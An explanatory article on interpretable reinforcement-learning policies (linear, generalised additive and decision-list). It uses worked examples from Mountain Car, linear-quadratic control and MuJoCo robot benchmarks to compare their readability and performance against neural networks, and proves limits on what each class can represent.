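# Linear, additive and rule-based policies in sequential decision-making: interpretability against performance

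## What are linear, additive and rule-based policies, and why replace a neural network with one?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Training produces a policy, which maps the state the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and a reader can learn almost nothing about what the agent will do from the numbers inside it. Linear, additive and rule-based policies instead use a formula, a few curves or a list of if-then statements, respectively, which a person can inspect line by line. They may also collect less reward than the network, and researchers disagree about how much less.

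### States, actions and return

A toy problem shows the parts. In Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, the documentation page of a standard simulation, a car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. The state consists of two numbers, a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07, where a negative velocity means movement to the left. The agent has three actions: push left, don't push, push right. At each step the simulation computes

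new velocity = velocity + 0.001 × push − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

where push is −1, 0 or +1, and then adds the new velocity to the position. The last term is gravity. At position 0, partway up the right-hand slope, gravity takes 0.0025 off the velocity while the engine can add back only 0.001. A car that starts from rest and simply pushes right therefore never arrives. It has to back up the left slope first and use the run-down.

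The car receives a reward of −1 at every step, and the episode ends when it reaches position 0.5 or after 200 steps. The return is the total reward over the episode, so a car that needs 120 steps has a return of −120. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the key concepts of the field, also gives a discounted version, in which a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1. Both versions measure how well a policy performs.

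Three further quantities describe how good a state or an action is under a given policy π. The value V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows π. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The difference is the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a good policy would need 80 more steps from some state, so V = −80, and that one push in the wrong direction would raise the total to 84, giving that push an advantage of −4. In another state the same mistake might add no steps, so its advantage would be 0. Some mistakes in a sequential task do much more harm than others, so a simple policy that has to make some mistakes should make ones that do little harm.

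### Reasons for wanting a readable policy

Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, sort the reasons into ethical, legal, operational and usability concerns. The operational concern is the most concrete. Engineers can examine a readable policy before deployment, check whether its decisions rest on meaningful relations or on coincidences in the training environment, and correct it.

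*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that people ask for interpretability when a good test score is not enough, because the quantity that training optimises fails to capture what they care about in use. One of its examples is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave asthmatic patients a lower risk. The data supported this because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors had used the model for triage, asthmatics would have lost the treatment that made the prediction true. Accuracy on held-out records from the same hospitals could not have exposed the problem, but anyone who read the model's term for asthma would have questioned why it lowered the predicted risk.

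People can understand a model's reasoning in two ways, which the literature often conflates. The first is to use an interpretable model, whose own form a person can follow. The much-cited *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues for this option and describes such a model as constrained in form, for instance by additivity or sparsity, so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know of the domain. The second is post-hoc explanation, which keeps the opaque model and adds a separate procedure, such as a heat map over an input image, a verbal justification or a simplified stand-in. Glanois and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for the first and "explainability" for the second, but note that both depend on the audience, since an engineer, an end user and a legislator want different things.

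### Trained on reward, or copied from an expert

A designer can obtain a simple policy directly by fixing a class of policies that count as readable and searching it for the one with the highest return. Glanois and colleagues point out that the designer must then solve the control problem and keep the policy readable at the same time, and that most of the fully readable policies in their survey of direct methods handle only toy problems.

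In the indirect route, the designer first trains a neural network, called the expert policy, with whatever algorithm works best. A second, simpler policy, called the surrogate, then learns from the expert's actions, action probabilities or value estimates, a process known as distillation. This second step is ordinary supervised learning, except that the designer can query the expert for as many training labels as needed. In 2021, Glanois and colleagues considered it still unclear which route produces the better readable policies.

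How a surrogate should be judged also depends on its use. If it replaces the network and drives the car, its return is what matters, and a surrogate that acts differently from the expert but reaches the flag just as fast is equally good. If the network keeps driving and the surrogate serves only to explain it, agreement with the expert matters most, because a surrogate that performs well by other means would mislead readers about how the network behaves. An explanatory surrogate may also be valid in only part of the state space. Papers on distillation don't always state which use is intended, even though the same surrogate may be suitable for only one of them.

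### The policy classes

Write the state as a list of features x = (x₁, …, xₙ). For continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joints, a linear policy is

a = Kx + b

where K is a table of weights with one row per component of the action and b is a list of constants. For discrete actions the policy computes one score per action and takes the action with the highest:

yₐ = wₐ₁x₁ + … + wₐₙxₙ + bₐ

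If the policy must give probabilities, a softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the highest-scoring action remains the most probable. A linear policy for m discrete actions has m(n + 1) parameters, or nine for Mountain Car. A modest neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units, the example size in OpenAI's tutorial, would have 4,547 for the same task.

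A generalised additive model, or GAM, keeps the sum and frees the terms. As *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) sets it out, each product of a weight and a feature gives way to a function of that feature:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here E[y] is the expected output and g is a link function that adapts the sum to the type of output: the identity for a continuous quantity, the logistic function for a yes-or-no choice. Each fⱼ is a shape function, a curve that a reader can plot. For example, a GAM can represent gravity in Mountain Car, −0.0025 × cos(3 × position), which a single weight on position can't. A GAM policy for discrete actions needs one such sum per action, so it has one curve for each pair of feature and action.

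The features in a GAM never interact: what velocity contributes is the same at every position. A GA2M relaxes this with pairwise terms,

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

each of which a reader can view as a heat map. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, introduced the best-known software for fitting these models, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds every function out of many shallow decision trees. The finished functions work as lookup tables: to make a prediction one looks up one entry per term, adds the entries and applies the link function. The same form has reached control problems, for example in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026).

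Rule-based policies drop the arithmetic. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, defined a decision list as a sequence of pairs

(f₁, v₁), (f₂, v₂), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ)

in which each f is a condition, each v is an output, and the last condition is always true. The output is the v that belongs to the first condition that holds. Rivest worked with true-or-false attributes and two outputs. In a policy the conditions are usually comparisons such as "velocity above 0.02", possibly several joined by "and", and the outputs are actions. He suggested reading such a list as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come first and the default comes last.

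In a decision tree, each internal node tests a feature, the result determines the next node, and the leaf at the end of the path gives the action. According to Rivest, a decision list has a simpler structure than a tree, because the search always ends when a condition holds, but it allows a more complicated condition at each step.

### A linear policy worked by hand

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a complete linear policy for Mountain Car. With p for position and v for velocity, its three scores are

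left = 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

no push = −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630

right = −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

Take a car near the valley floor, at p = −0.5, first rolling right at 0.01 and then rolling left at the same speed.

| Score | v = +0.01 | v = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| left | −0.4845 − 0.3083 + 0.575 = −0.218 | −0.4845 + 0.3083 + 0.575 = **0.399** |
| no push | 0.1025 + 0.2259 − 0.630 = −0.302 | 0.1025 − 0.2259 − 0.630 = −0.753 |
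| right | 0.3815 + 0.0824 + 0.054 = **0.518** | 0.3815 − 0.0824 + 0.054 = 0.353 |

The car pushes right in the first case and left in the second. It adds to the motion it already has, which is how it gets out of the valley.

To find where the choice flips, set the left and right scores equal. At p = −0.5 this gives 0.0905 − 30.830v = 0.4355 + 8.237v, so v is about −0.009. The behaviour at this position therefore fits on one line:

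if velocity > −0.009, push right; otherwise push left.

The one exception is above a velocity of about 0.067, close to the simulation's limit, where the "no push" score is highest. A decision list handles this by checking for this case first: if velocity > 0.067, don't push; else if velocity > −0.009, push right; else push left. The order matters because a car at 0.068 meets both conditions.

The velocity threshold between pushing left and pushing right changes with position, along the line v = 0.0443p + 0.0133, so the rule is exact (up to rounding) only at p = −0.5. At p = −1, high on the left slope, the car pushes right even when it is rolling left at 0.03. At p = −0.2, it pushes right only when it is moving right faster than about 0.004. A rule list whose conditions each test one feature can only approximate this sloped line in steps, and smaller steps require more rules.

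Reading the weights in this example one row at a time is misleading, because only the differences between scores affect the action. If the same linear expression were added to all three scores, the car would behave exactly as before. The weight of 8.237 on velocity in the "right" score therefore means little by itself. Velocity's effect on the choice between left and right depends on the gap between 8.237 and −30.830.

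### Fidelity and simulatability

Fidelity is the agreement between a surrogate and its expert, usually measured as the share of states in which both choose the same action. For example, if the linear policy above is the expert, its surrogate could be an even simpler rule that pushes right when the velocity is zero or positive and left otherwise. At p = −0.5, the two disagree for velocities between −0.009 and 0, and again above 0.067. If all velocities from −0.07 to 0.07 count equally, fidelity is about 92 per cent. But most of the disagreement is at low speeds, and the car moves slowly early in an episode, so fidelity over the states it visits then may well be lower. A fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which states it covers. It also does not determine the return, because the simpler rule might reach the flag sooner or later than the expert.

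The most useful definition of readability is Lipton's simulatability. In the strict sense, a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton distinguishes two senses of this, the size of the whole model and the work needed for a single prediction. A full binary tree ten tests deep contains 1,023 tests, but each decision uses only ten of them, so tracing an action is easy even though reading the whole policy is hard. The two senses nearly coincide for a linear policy, because every decision uses every weight. A decision list falls in between. A reader can stop at the first rule that applies, but to understand why the twentieth rule applied, they have to know that the previous nineteen didn't. Kohler and colleagues measure the work per prediction in seconds and the size of the model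 in bytes of program text.

On either reading, no class of model is inherently simulatable. Lipton says this of linear models, rule lists and trees, and adds that a compact neural network may be more transparent than an unwieldy model of any of these kinds. Even linear policies can be large. One for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state features and six action components, needs 108 numbers. One for the Atari game Seaquest, which has 180 features and 18 actions in the version that Kohler and colleagues use, needs 3,258. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* cites the old estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, plus or minus two. Sequential tasks add to the load because the calculation is repeated at every step. One Mountain Car decision takes six multiplications, but an episode that runs to the time limit takes 1,200, and someone who wants to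 know why the car failed may have to follow many of them.

The inputs have to make sense too. Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, so a short formula over features that nobody can name is not decomposable. Even when the features have names, their weights can change depending on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

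How much return a policy gives up for this readability depends in part on what its class can express. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) distilled neural and tree-based experts into linear policies with a method that weights mistakes by their advantage. They named the limited expressiveness of linear models as a key limitation, since such models may struggle with more intricate dynamics, and suggested generalised additive models or decision rules for future work. This problem is called misspecification. The chosen class contains no exact copy of the expert, so the surrogate acts differently in some states even with unlimited data and perfect fitting. Additive models and rules enlarge the class, or at least change which experts it can copy, but they also give the reader more to read. Neither the paper's experiments nor its theory settles whether the return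 they recover justifies the extra reading.

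## How well can a linear policy perform?

In one family of control problems, the best policy of any kind is linear. Most tasks fall outside that family, and the evidence on how well linear policies perform on them comes from experiments, some of which surprised the researchers who ran them.

### Where the best policy is linear

Control theorists call the family linear-quadratic control. The next state is a weighted sum of the current state x and the action u, plus random noise, and each step has a cost that is quadratic in both:

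next x = Ax + Bu + noise

cost = xᵀQx + uᵀRu

The matrices A and B describe the system. Q sets the penalty for being away from the target, which is zero, and R sets the penalty for effort. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) restate the classical result that, under mild conditions, anyone who knows A and B can compute an optimal policy of the form u = Kx by solving an algebraic Riccati equation.

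A one-dimensional case shows why. Let x be the deviation from a target, let the action shift it directly, so that the next deviation is x + u, and let each step cost x² + 2u². Now work backwards from the end of the episode. On the last step the action can no longer change anything that counts, so the best choice is u = 0 and the cost is x². One step earlier, the controller has to minimise

x² + 2u² + (x + u)²

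Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives 4u + 2(x + u) = 0, so u = −x/3. Putting this back in gives a total cost of 1.667x², which is again a number times x². The same argument therefore works for the step before, and for every step before that. If the remaining cost is Px², the best action is

u = −P/(2 + P) × x

and the cost one step earlier is (1 + 2P/(2 + P))x². Minimising a quadratic always produces an action proportional to the state, and substituting that action always produces another quadratic.

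Starting from P = 1, the sequence goes 1.667, 1.909, 1.977 and settles at 2, which solves the example's Riccati equation, 1 + 2 × 2/4 = 2. The matching policy is u = −0.5x, which removes half the deviation at every step. A deviation of 8 shrinks to 4, 2, 1 and so on, at a total cost of 128. Removing the whole deviation at once would cost 192, and removing a quarter at a time about 165. Noise raises the expected cost but does not change the policy, because no action can influence the noise.

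The argument depends on its assumptions. If the controller could shift x by at most 1 per step, it could not make the shift of 4 that the rule prescribes at a deviation of 8. Mountain Car violates all of the assumptions, since gravity enters through a cosine, the engine has a fixed strength, and the reward counts steps. Still, many systems behave almost linearly near the point where an operator wants to hold them, and linear control is routine in industry. *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) describes the widely used PID controller, whose action is a weighted sum of the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The policy consists of just these three weights, but choosing them well is hard.

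### Linear policies on simulated robots

Walking is a much harder problem, because the robots have fewer motors than ways to move and the forces on them jump whenever a foot touches the ground. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) asked whether such tasks needed the multi-layer networks then in use. They took six benchmark tasks from OpenAI Gym, in which bodies ranging from a swimmer to a humanoid learn to move in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Their linear policy turned joint positions, joint velocities and, in some tasks, contact information directly into motor torques. They also tried a "radial basis function" (RBF) policy, which applies a set of random sine waves to the state and takes a weighted sum of the results. They trained both with a natural policy gradient, which improves the weights step by step and limits how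 much each step changes the policy's behaviour.

Mania and colleagues kept the linear policy and simplified the training. Their random search starts with every weight at zero. Each round, it draws random changes to the weight matrix and tests each change in two episodes, one with the change added and one with it subtracted. It then moves the weights along each change in proportion to the difference in return. The full version divides each update by the standard deviation of the returns, rescales the state features to comparable ranges, and ignores changes that gave low returns whether added or subtracted. The policy remains linear because the rescaling can be folded into the weights. Without the rescaling, the search never solved the humanoid task.

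The first three columns of returns in the table come from Rajeswaran and colleagues, who took the network returns from published results for trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), then a leading training method. The last column comes from Mania and colleagues.

| Task | Linear, natural gradient | RBF, natural gradient | Network, TRPO | Best linear, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 | 365 |
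| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 | 3,909 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 | 6,722 |
| Walker2d | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 | 5,146 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 | 11,600 |

With exploration noise switched off, the linear policies of 2017 beat the network only on Swimmer. They came within 1 per cent of it on Hopper and Humanoid, and fell 6 to 14 per cent short on the other three tasks. With the noise on, they scored about a fifth lower than the network on HalfCheetah and Ant.

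The returns in the last column beat the TRPO network's on every task, but each is the best result over all training configurations and three random seeds. They show that good linear policies exist but give little indication of what one training run will achieve. Mania and colleagues tested this separately with 100 seeds per task. Random search succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on five of the tasks and 20 per cent of the time on Walker2d. They could run this many seeds because linear policies are so quick to train. Half of the humanoid runs reached a return of 6,000 within 21 minutes on one 48-processor machine, compared with about a day for TRPO.

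The humanoid task gives 5 points for every step on which the body has not fallen, so a humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps scores almost 5,000. Most of the 6,440 and the 6,482 in the table could therefore come from staying upright, and their closeness is weak evidence about walking. Mania and colleagues removed this bonus during training because the search otherwise settled on policies that stood still for the whole episode. Their score of 11,600 clearly involves movement, though not always the desired kind, since the gaits they found included hopping on one leg, walking backwards and a swirling motion.

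TRPO was also a relatively weak baseline. Mania and colleagues compared random search with newer methods after equal amounts of simulation, reading the network scores off published graphs. In most rows of the table, the strongest network was trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a 2018 method.

| Task | Simulation steps | Linear, random search | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 million | 361 | about 120 (TRPO) |
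| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | about 3,000 (SAC) |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | about 3,500 (SAC) |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | about 2,500 (SAC) |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | about 11,500 (SAC) |

On HalfCheetah the network scored more than twice as high, and the best linear policy from any of Mania and colleagues' runs scored 6,722, only 58 per cent of the network's score. They nevertheless concluded that linear policies are "perfectly adequate" for these tasks, which is too strong for HalfCheetah. The search might have missed a better linear policy, but its results varied less between seeds on HalfCheetah than on any other task, which suggests a limit of linear policies rather than bad luck.

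### Narrow starts and single trajectories

Rajeswaran and colleagues questioned the benchmarks. Every episode starts from almost the same posture and, in most of the tasks, ends as soon as the body falls. The policy is therefore trained only on states close to one gait, and they called the result "trajectory centric". Their walker walked well if it started upright and close to its usual stride, but a small push made it fall, and it could not get up. The swimmer could not turn back if something changed its heading.

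Such conditions favour a linear policy. Almost any smooth function is close to a straight line over a small enough region, so a policy that stays close to one gait needs little flexibility. To remove this advantage, Rajeswaran and colleagues redesigned four of the tasks. They started some walker episodes with the body lying on the ground, so one policy had to learn both to get up and to walk. They also gave the swimmer and ant random starting headings and made the bodies heavier or weaker.

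On the redesigned walker, the linear policy got up and moved forward, but with a less efficient gait. An RBF policy with 500 sine features did best, and a neural network came second. Rajeswaran and colleagues wrote that the linear policies were not exemplary but "were not terrible either". Training from a wider range of starting states also made policies better at resisting pushes they had not met in training. Much of the original brittleness therefore came from the training conditions rather than the policy class.

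### One matrix per moment

Work since these two papers has moved away from applying a single fixed matrix to raw joint readings. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) object that the policies of Mania and colleagues exploit unrealistic high-frequency leg motions. Mania and colleagues had themselves warned that an algorithm can score well by exploiting quirks of a simulator.

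The alternative that Xie and colleagues propose is a linear policy whose weights change over time. The task is to imitate a reference motion, such as a recording of a person doing a backflip. At time t the action is

aₜ = Kₜsₜ + kₜ + âₜ

where sₜ is the state of the body and âₜ holds the joint angles from the recording. A small neural network supplies the matrix Kₜ and the constants kₜ, but it sees only the reference motion and never the body's actual state. For a fixed recording, the outcome is therefore a list of linear policies, one per moment. The backwards calculation above had the same form: with few steps left the controller removed a third of the deviation, and with many steps left a half.

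Time-varying linear policies were enough for walking, running, cartwheels, backflips, vaults, wall climbing and a 15-second table tennis drill. Xie and colleagues found that they performed about as well as ordinary networks and sometimes better, a result they call surprising. The policies also worked on a physical robot, the four-legged Spot with an arm. The team computed the matrices in advance and played them back in order, with no network running on the robot. One cycle of Spot's pacing gait lasts 0.6 seconds and the matrix changes 15 times a second, so nine matrices cover the whole gait.

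The method needs a recorded motion to imitate, and the recording supplies much of the plan that a policy would otherwise have to work out. The backflip was also less smooth than with a well-tuned network, perhaps because it is near the limit of what a linear policy can do. Reading the policy for the table tennis drill would mean going through 450 matrices, 30 for each second of motion, each with one row for each of the body's 28 joints. Xie and colleagues think that such policies might be easier to explain than a network, but they did not test this on readers.

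### Linear in the state or linear in features

The RBF policy beat the plain linear one on five of the six original tasks, and its inventors still count it as linear in its trainable weights. The general form is

a = Kφ(x) + b

where φ turns the raw state into a new list of features. With φ(x) = x this is the linear policy of the previous section. Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, insist on the difference: a policy that is linear in features may perform better, but the transformation gets in the way of anyone trying to read it.

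How much it gets in the way depends on φ. Each feature of the RBF policy is

sin((P₁x₁ + … + Pₙxₙ)/ν + c)

where the weights P and the shift c are random numbers and ν is a scale. Every feature mixes all the joints, so a weight of 0.4 on the 212th sine wave tells a reader nothing about knees or hips. Rajeswaran and colleagues point out that the policy amounts to a two-layer neural network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. *RANDPOL* (2025) applied the same idea to the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and reported locomotion comparable to that of a fully trained network with far fewer trainable parameters. Linearity makes these policies easier to train. It doesn't make them readable.

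Features designed by an engineer can improve a linear policy's performance and keep it interpretable. The accumulated error in a PID controller is one such feature, and operators understand what it means. In Mountain Car, adding cos(3 × position) to the state would let a linear policy use the exact form of gravity's effect, and an engineer could label its weight "response to gravity". Paigwar, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion on Sloped Terrains*, used the random search of Mania and colleagues to train a linear policy for the quadruped Stoch 2. The policy takes only the torso's orientation and the ground's slope as inputs, and in simulation the robot coped with changing slopes and with pushes. But the policy only adjusts the paths that the feet follow, while conventional software converts those paths into joint angles and tracks them. Reading the weights therefore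 shows how the gait responds to a slope, but very little about how the robot walks.

Akrour and colleagues doubt that a linear policy over many raw state variables is interpretable unless most of its weights are zero. They add that restricting the policy to the raw state can severely limit its quality. As a readable example, they cite a medical treatment policy that a reader could view as a whole because its state has only two dimensions.

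### Extracting a linear rule from a network

So far every linear policy has learned from reward or from control theory. SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, introduced, instead derives one from a trained network. It starts from the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members according to what each one adds. Here the members are the n state features and the earnings are the network's output. The share of feature i is

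φᵢ = Σ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)!/n! × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every set C of other features, and v(C) is the network's average output over the states it visits, given only the values of the features in C.

With two features, the formula can be worked by hand, as in this example with invented numbers. A Mountain Car network outputs +1 for right and −1 for left, and its average output over all states is 0. In the current state it outputs +1. Given only the velocity, its average output would be 0.8, and given only the position, 0.2. Velocity then gets ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.8, and position gets ½(0.2 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.2. The shares always add up to the output in the current state minus the average output, which is 1 here.

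SILVER computes this pair of numbers, the Shapley vector, for many states from the network's episodes. K-means clustering then groups the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions. Next, SILVER finds boundary points, which are equally far from the centres of two clusters and represent states where the network could choose either action. It looks up these states using its stored pairs of states and Shapley vectors, then fits a linear function f through them by regression. The finished policy chooses one action where f is positive and the other where it isn't, and a reader can follow it without the network or the Shapley values.

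Li and colleagues prove that a unique boundary between the actions exists in the space of Shapley vectors. It exists because the values in each vector add up to the same total for all "right" states and to a different total for all "left" states, so the two groups lie on parallel planes. The proof allows the boundary in the original state space to have any shape. Li and colleagues assume it is straight only when they fit it by regression.

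They tested SILVER on networks trained with three common algorithms: deep Q-learning (DQN), proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C). In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole by pushing left or right. The rule extracted from the DQN network is to push right if

0.5 × position + 0.687 × velocity + 1.09 × angle + angular velocity + 0.018 ≥ 0

and left otherwise. If the pole leans to the right by 0.05 radians and nothing moves, the sum is about 0.07 and the cart pushes right, back under the pole. Over ten test episodes, the rules from all three networks earned the maximum return of 500.

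In a version of Mountain Car without the "don't push" action, the DQN rule is to push right if velocity ≥ 0.013 × position + 0.0033. At position −0.5 the threshold is −0.003, close to the −0.009 in the policy that Kohler and colleagues printed. This rule did slightly worse than its network, while the rules from PPO and A2C did better than theirs, again over ten episodes. The PPO and A2C results are hard to reconcile with their printed formulas, which push left only when the car rolls left faster than 0.09. The standard simulation caps its speed at 0.07, so the rules as printed always push right, which cannot get the car out of the valley. Either the formulas contain an error or the experiment used different units.

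Several properties of these tasks suit the method. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2025) note that the method assumes well-defined features and exactly two actions. Two actions need one boundary, but nine need 36, one for each pair. With nine actions, a state can also lie near several clusters at once, so distance no longer shows which action the network would take. Qian and Zhao extended the method to Atari games with more actions, and *ReShap* (2026) did too. The number of features matters because the Shapley formula runs over every subset of them. There are 4 subsets for Mountain Car, 16 for CartPole and 131,072 for HalfCheetah, which has 17 features.

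CartPole is also well suited to linear rules, whatever method is used to find them. Its physics is almost linear near the upright position, so the argument from linear-quadratic control nearly applies. Its return is also capped at 500, so a rule can get a perfect score without closely matching the network.

### A good linear policy and a good linear copy

The robot experiments show that some linear policy earns a high return, but SILVER's users need the linear policy closest to a particular expert to earn one. In linear-quadratic control, the optimal expert is itself linear, so the closest linear policy is the expert. In other problems, the linear policy closest to the expert can earn a low return even when another linear policy earns a high one.

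Suppose a vehicle approaches an obstacle and can make one sideways move. Its offset x from the centre of the obstacle is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and it crashes if it ends up within 0.5 of the centre. The expert moves 1 to the right if it is right of centre and 1 to the left if it is left of centre, and never crashes. The linear policy that copies these moves with the smallest squared error is a = 1.5x, where a is the sideways move. It takes the vehicle to 2.5x, which is a crash for every offset between −0.2 and 0.2, a fifth of all cases. The linear policy a = 1 − x always ends at position 1 and never crashes, but it is a much worse copy of the expert. Its average squared error is 3.3, against 0.25 for a = 1.5x, because it passes on the right even where the expert would pass on the left.

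Akrour and colleagues make the same point about robots, where a simple policy may need a vastly different strategy from a complex one, such as crawling instead of running. The simple policy can learn to crawl from reward, but not by copying a policy that runs. They add that even small differences from the expert lead the copy into states the expert rarely visits, where further differences build up. For these reasons they prefer to learn the readable policy directly.

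Imitation experiments fit this distinction but don't isolate it. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) trained linear policies to imitate experts on the MuJoCo tasks. The policies performed reasonably well on most tasks but were not competitive on Ant and Humanoid within a reasonable training time. Mania and colleagues had found high-scoring linear policies for earlier versions of both, so the failure doesn't show that linear policies are too weak for these tasks. The search may have needed longer, or the experts may have moved in ways no linear policy can reproduce.

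## What can additive models and decision lists represent that a linear policy cannot?

When a task has a finite set of actions, a policy divides the state space into regions, one for each action. A surrogate can copy its expert exactly only if its model class can represent the expert's regions. Fern, Yoon and Givan (2006), in *Approximate Policy Iteration with a Policy Language Bias*, describe a policy as a classifier that maps states to actions. Theorems about the regions of linear, additive and rule-based classifiers therefore apply to policies too.

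### The regions of a linear policy

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc but not a ring. The states in which a linear policy chooses a given action form a convex region.

To prove this, take two states s and t in which the policy chooses action A, and let B be any other action. The gap between their scores, g(x) = score of A − score of B, is itself a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Any state between s and t has the form z = λs + (1 − λ)t with λ between 0 and 1, and at that state

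g(z) = λg(s) + (1 − λ)g(t)

Both gaps on the right are positive, so g(z) is positive too. The same argument applies to every other action, so the policy also chooses A at z. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) gives a version of this proof for the last layer of a neural network and credits it to a textbook by Bishop and Nasrabadi.

*Exact Natarajan Dimension of Homogeneous Multiclass Linear Predictors* (2026) breaks ties in favor of the lowest-numbered label. The regions remain convex under this rule (worked here). The policy chooses action A when A scores higher than every lower-numbered action and at least as high as every higher-numbered one. If two states meet both conditions, so does their average.

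A linear policy therefore cannot take the same action in two separate parts of the state space, or all the way around an area where it takes a different one, but a neural expert can. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, reports that each decision region of a network built from rectifier units is a union of polyhedra, and that two layers are enough to produce disconnected regions. The survey adds that disconnected regions require a layer with more units than the network has inputs. A Mountain Car network with two inputs and 64 units per layer meets that condition.

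### One reading with two danger zones

Suppose the state is a single sensor reading x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the expert intervenes when x is below −0.5 or above 0.5. The expert intervenes at −0.8 and 0.8 but not at 0, halfway between them, so its "intervene" region is not convex and no linear policy can copy the expert.

The best linear policy is right in 75 per cent of states (calculated here). With one reading and two actions, a linear policy can switch actions at only one threshold, as in "intervene when x is above t". If t is 0.5, the policy is wrong only in the quarter of states below −0.5. Raising t makes it miss some high readings as well. Lowering t to between −0.5 and 0.5 adds false alarms in the middle, and if t is below −0.5, the policy is wrong across the whole middle half. By symmetry, "intervene when x is below t" does no better. Always intervening or never intervening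 is right half the time.

A GAM copies the expert exactly with one curve, such as f(x) = |x| − 0.5, if it intervenes where the curve is positive. A decision list needs two rules and a default: if x < −0.5, intervene; else if x > 0.5, intervene; else do nothing. Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, describe linear models as GAMs whose shape functions must all be linear. A GAM can therefore represent every linear policy, as well as some policies, like this expert's, that a linear policy cannot.

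The linear policy fails here only because the expert takes the same action at both ends. A thermostat that heats at low readings and cools at high ones has three convex regions, and the scores −x for heating, 0.5 for doing nothing and x for cooling reproduce it. A designer can handle the original expert the same way by splitting "intervene" into "intervene, low" and "intervene, high". *Data-Free/Data-Sparse Softmax Parameter Estimation with Structured Class Geometries* (2018) does this in two dimensions, where the outside of a five-sided polygon needs at least five labels, one for each side. The designer can also add x² to the state, since x² − 0.25 is positive exactly where the expert intervenes. Both remedies require knowing in advance where a linear policy will fail, whereas a GAM learns its curves from the data.

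### Four corners that defeat every additive policy

GAMs have a limit of their own. Take two features that are each 0 or 1, and an expert that acts when exactly one of them is 1 and waits otherwise. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or. The difference between a GAM policy's sums for "act" and "wait" is again a constant plus one function per feature. Call it c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂). To copy the expert, it has to satisfy

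c + f₁(0) + f₂(1) > 0

c + f₁(1) + f₂(0) > 0

c + f₁(0) + f₂(0) < 0

c + f₁(1) + f₂(1) < 0

Adding the first two lines gives 2c + f₁(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(0) + f₂(1) > 0, and adding the last two gives the same expression < 0, so no choice of curves can satisfy all four lines (worked here). An additive policy can therefore get at most three of the four corners right. The linear score x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 also gets three right, so the curves offer no improvement on this problem.

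The argument also covers continuous features, because it applies to the four corners of any rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the expert acts when their signs differ. Every state belongs to a group of four mirror images, (±x₁, ±x₂), and an additive policy gets at least one state in each group wrong. Its error is therefore at least 25 per cent, however much data it has and however flexible its curves are.

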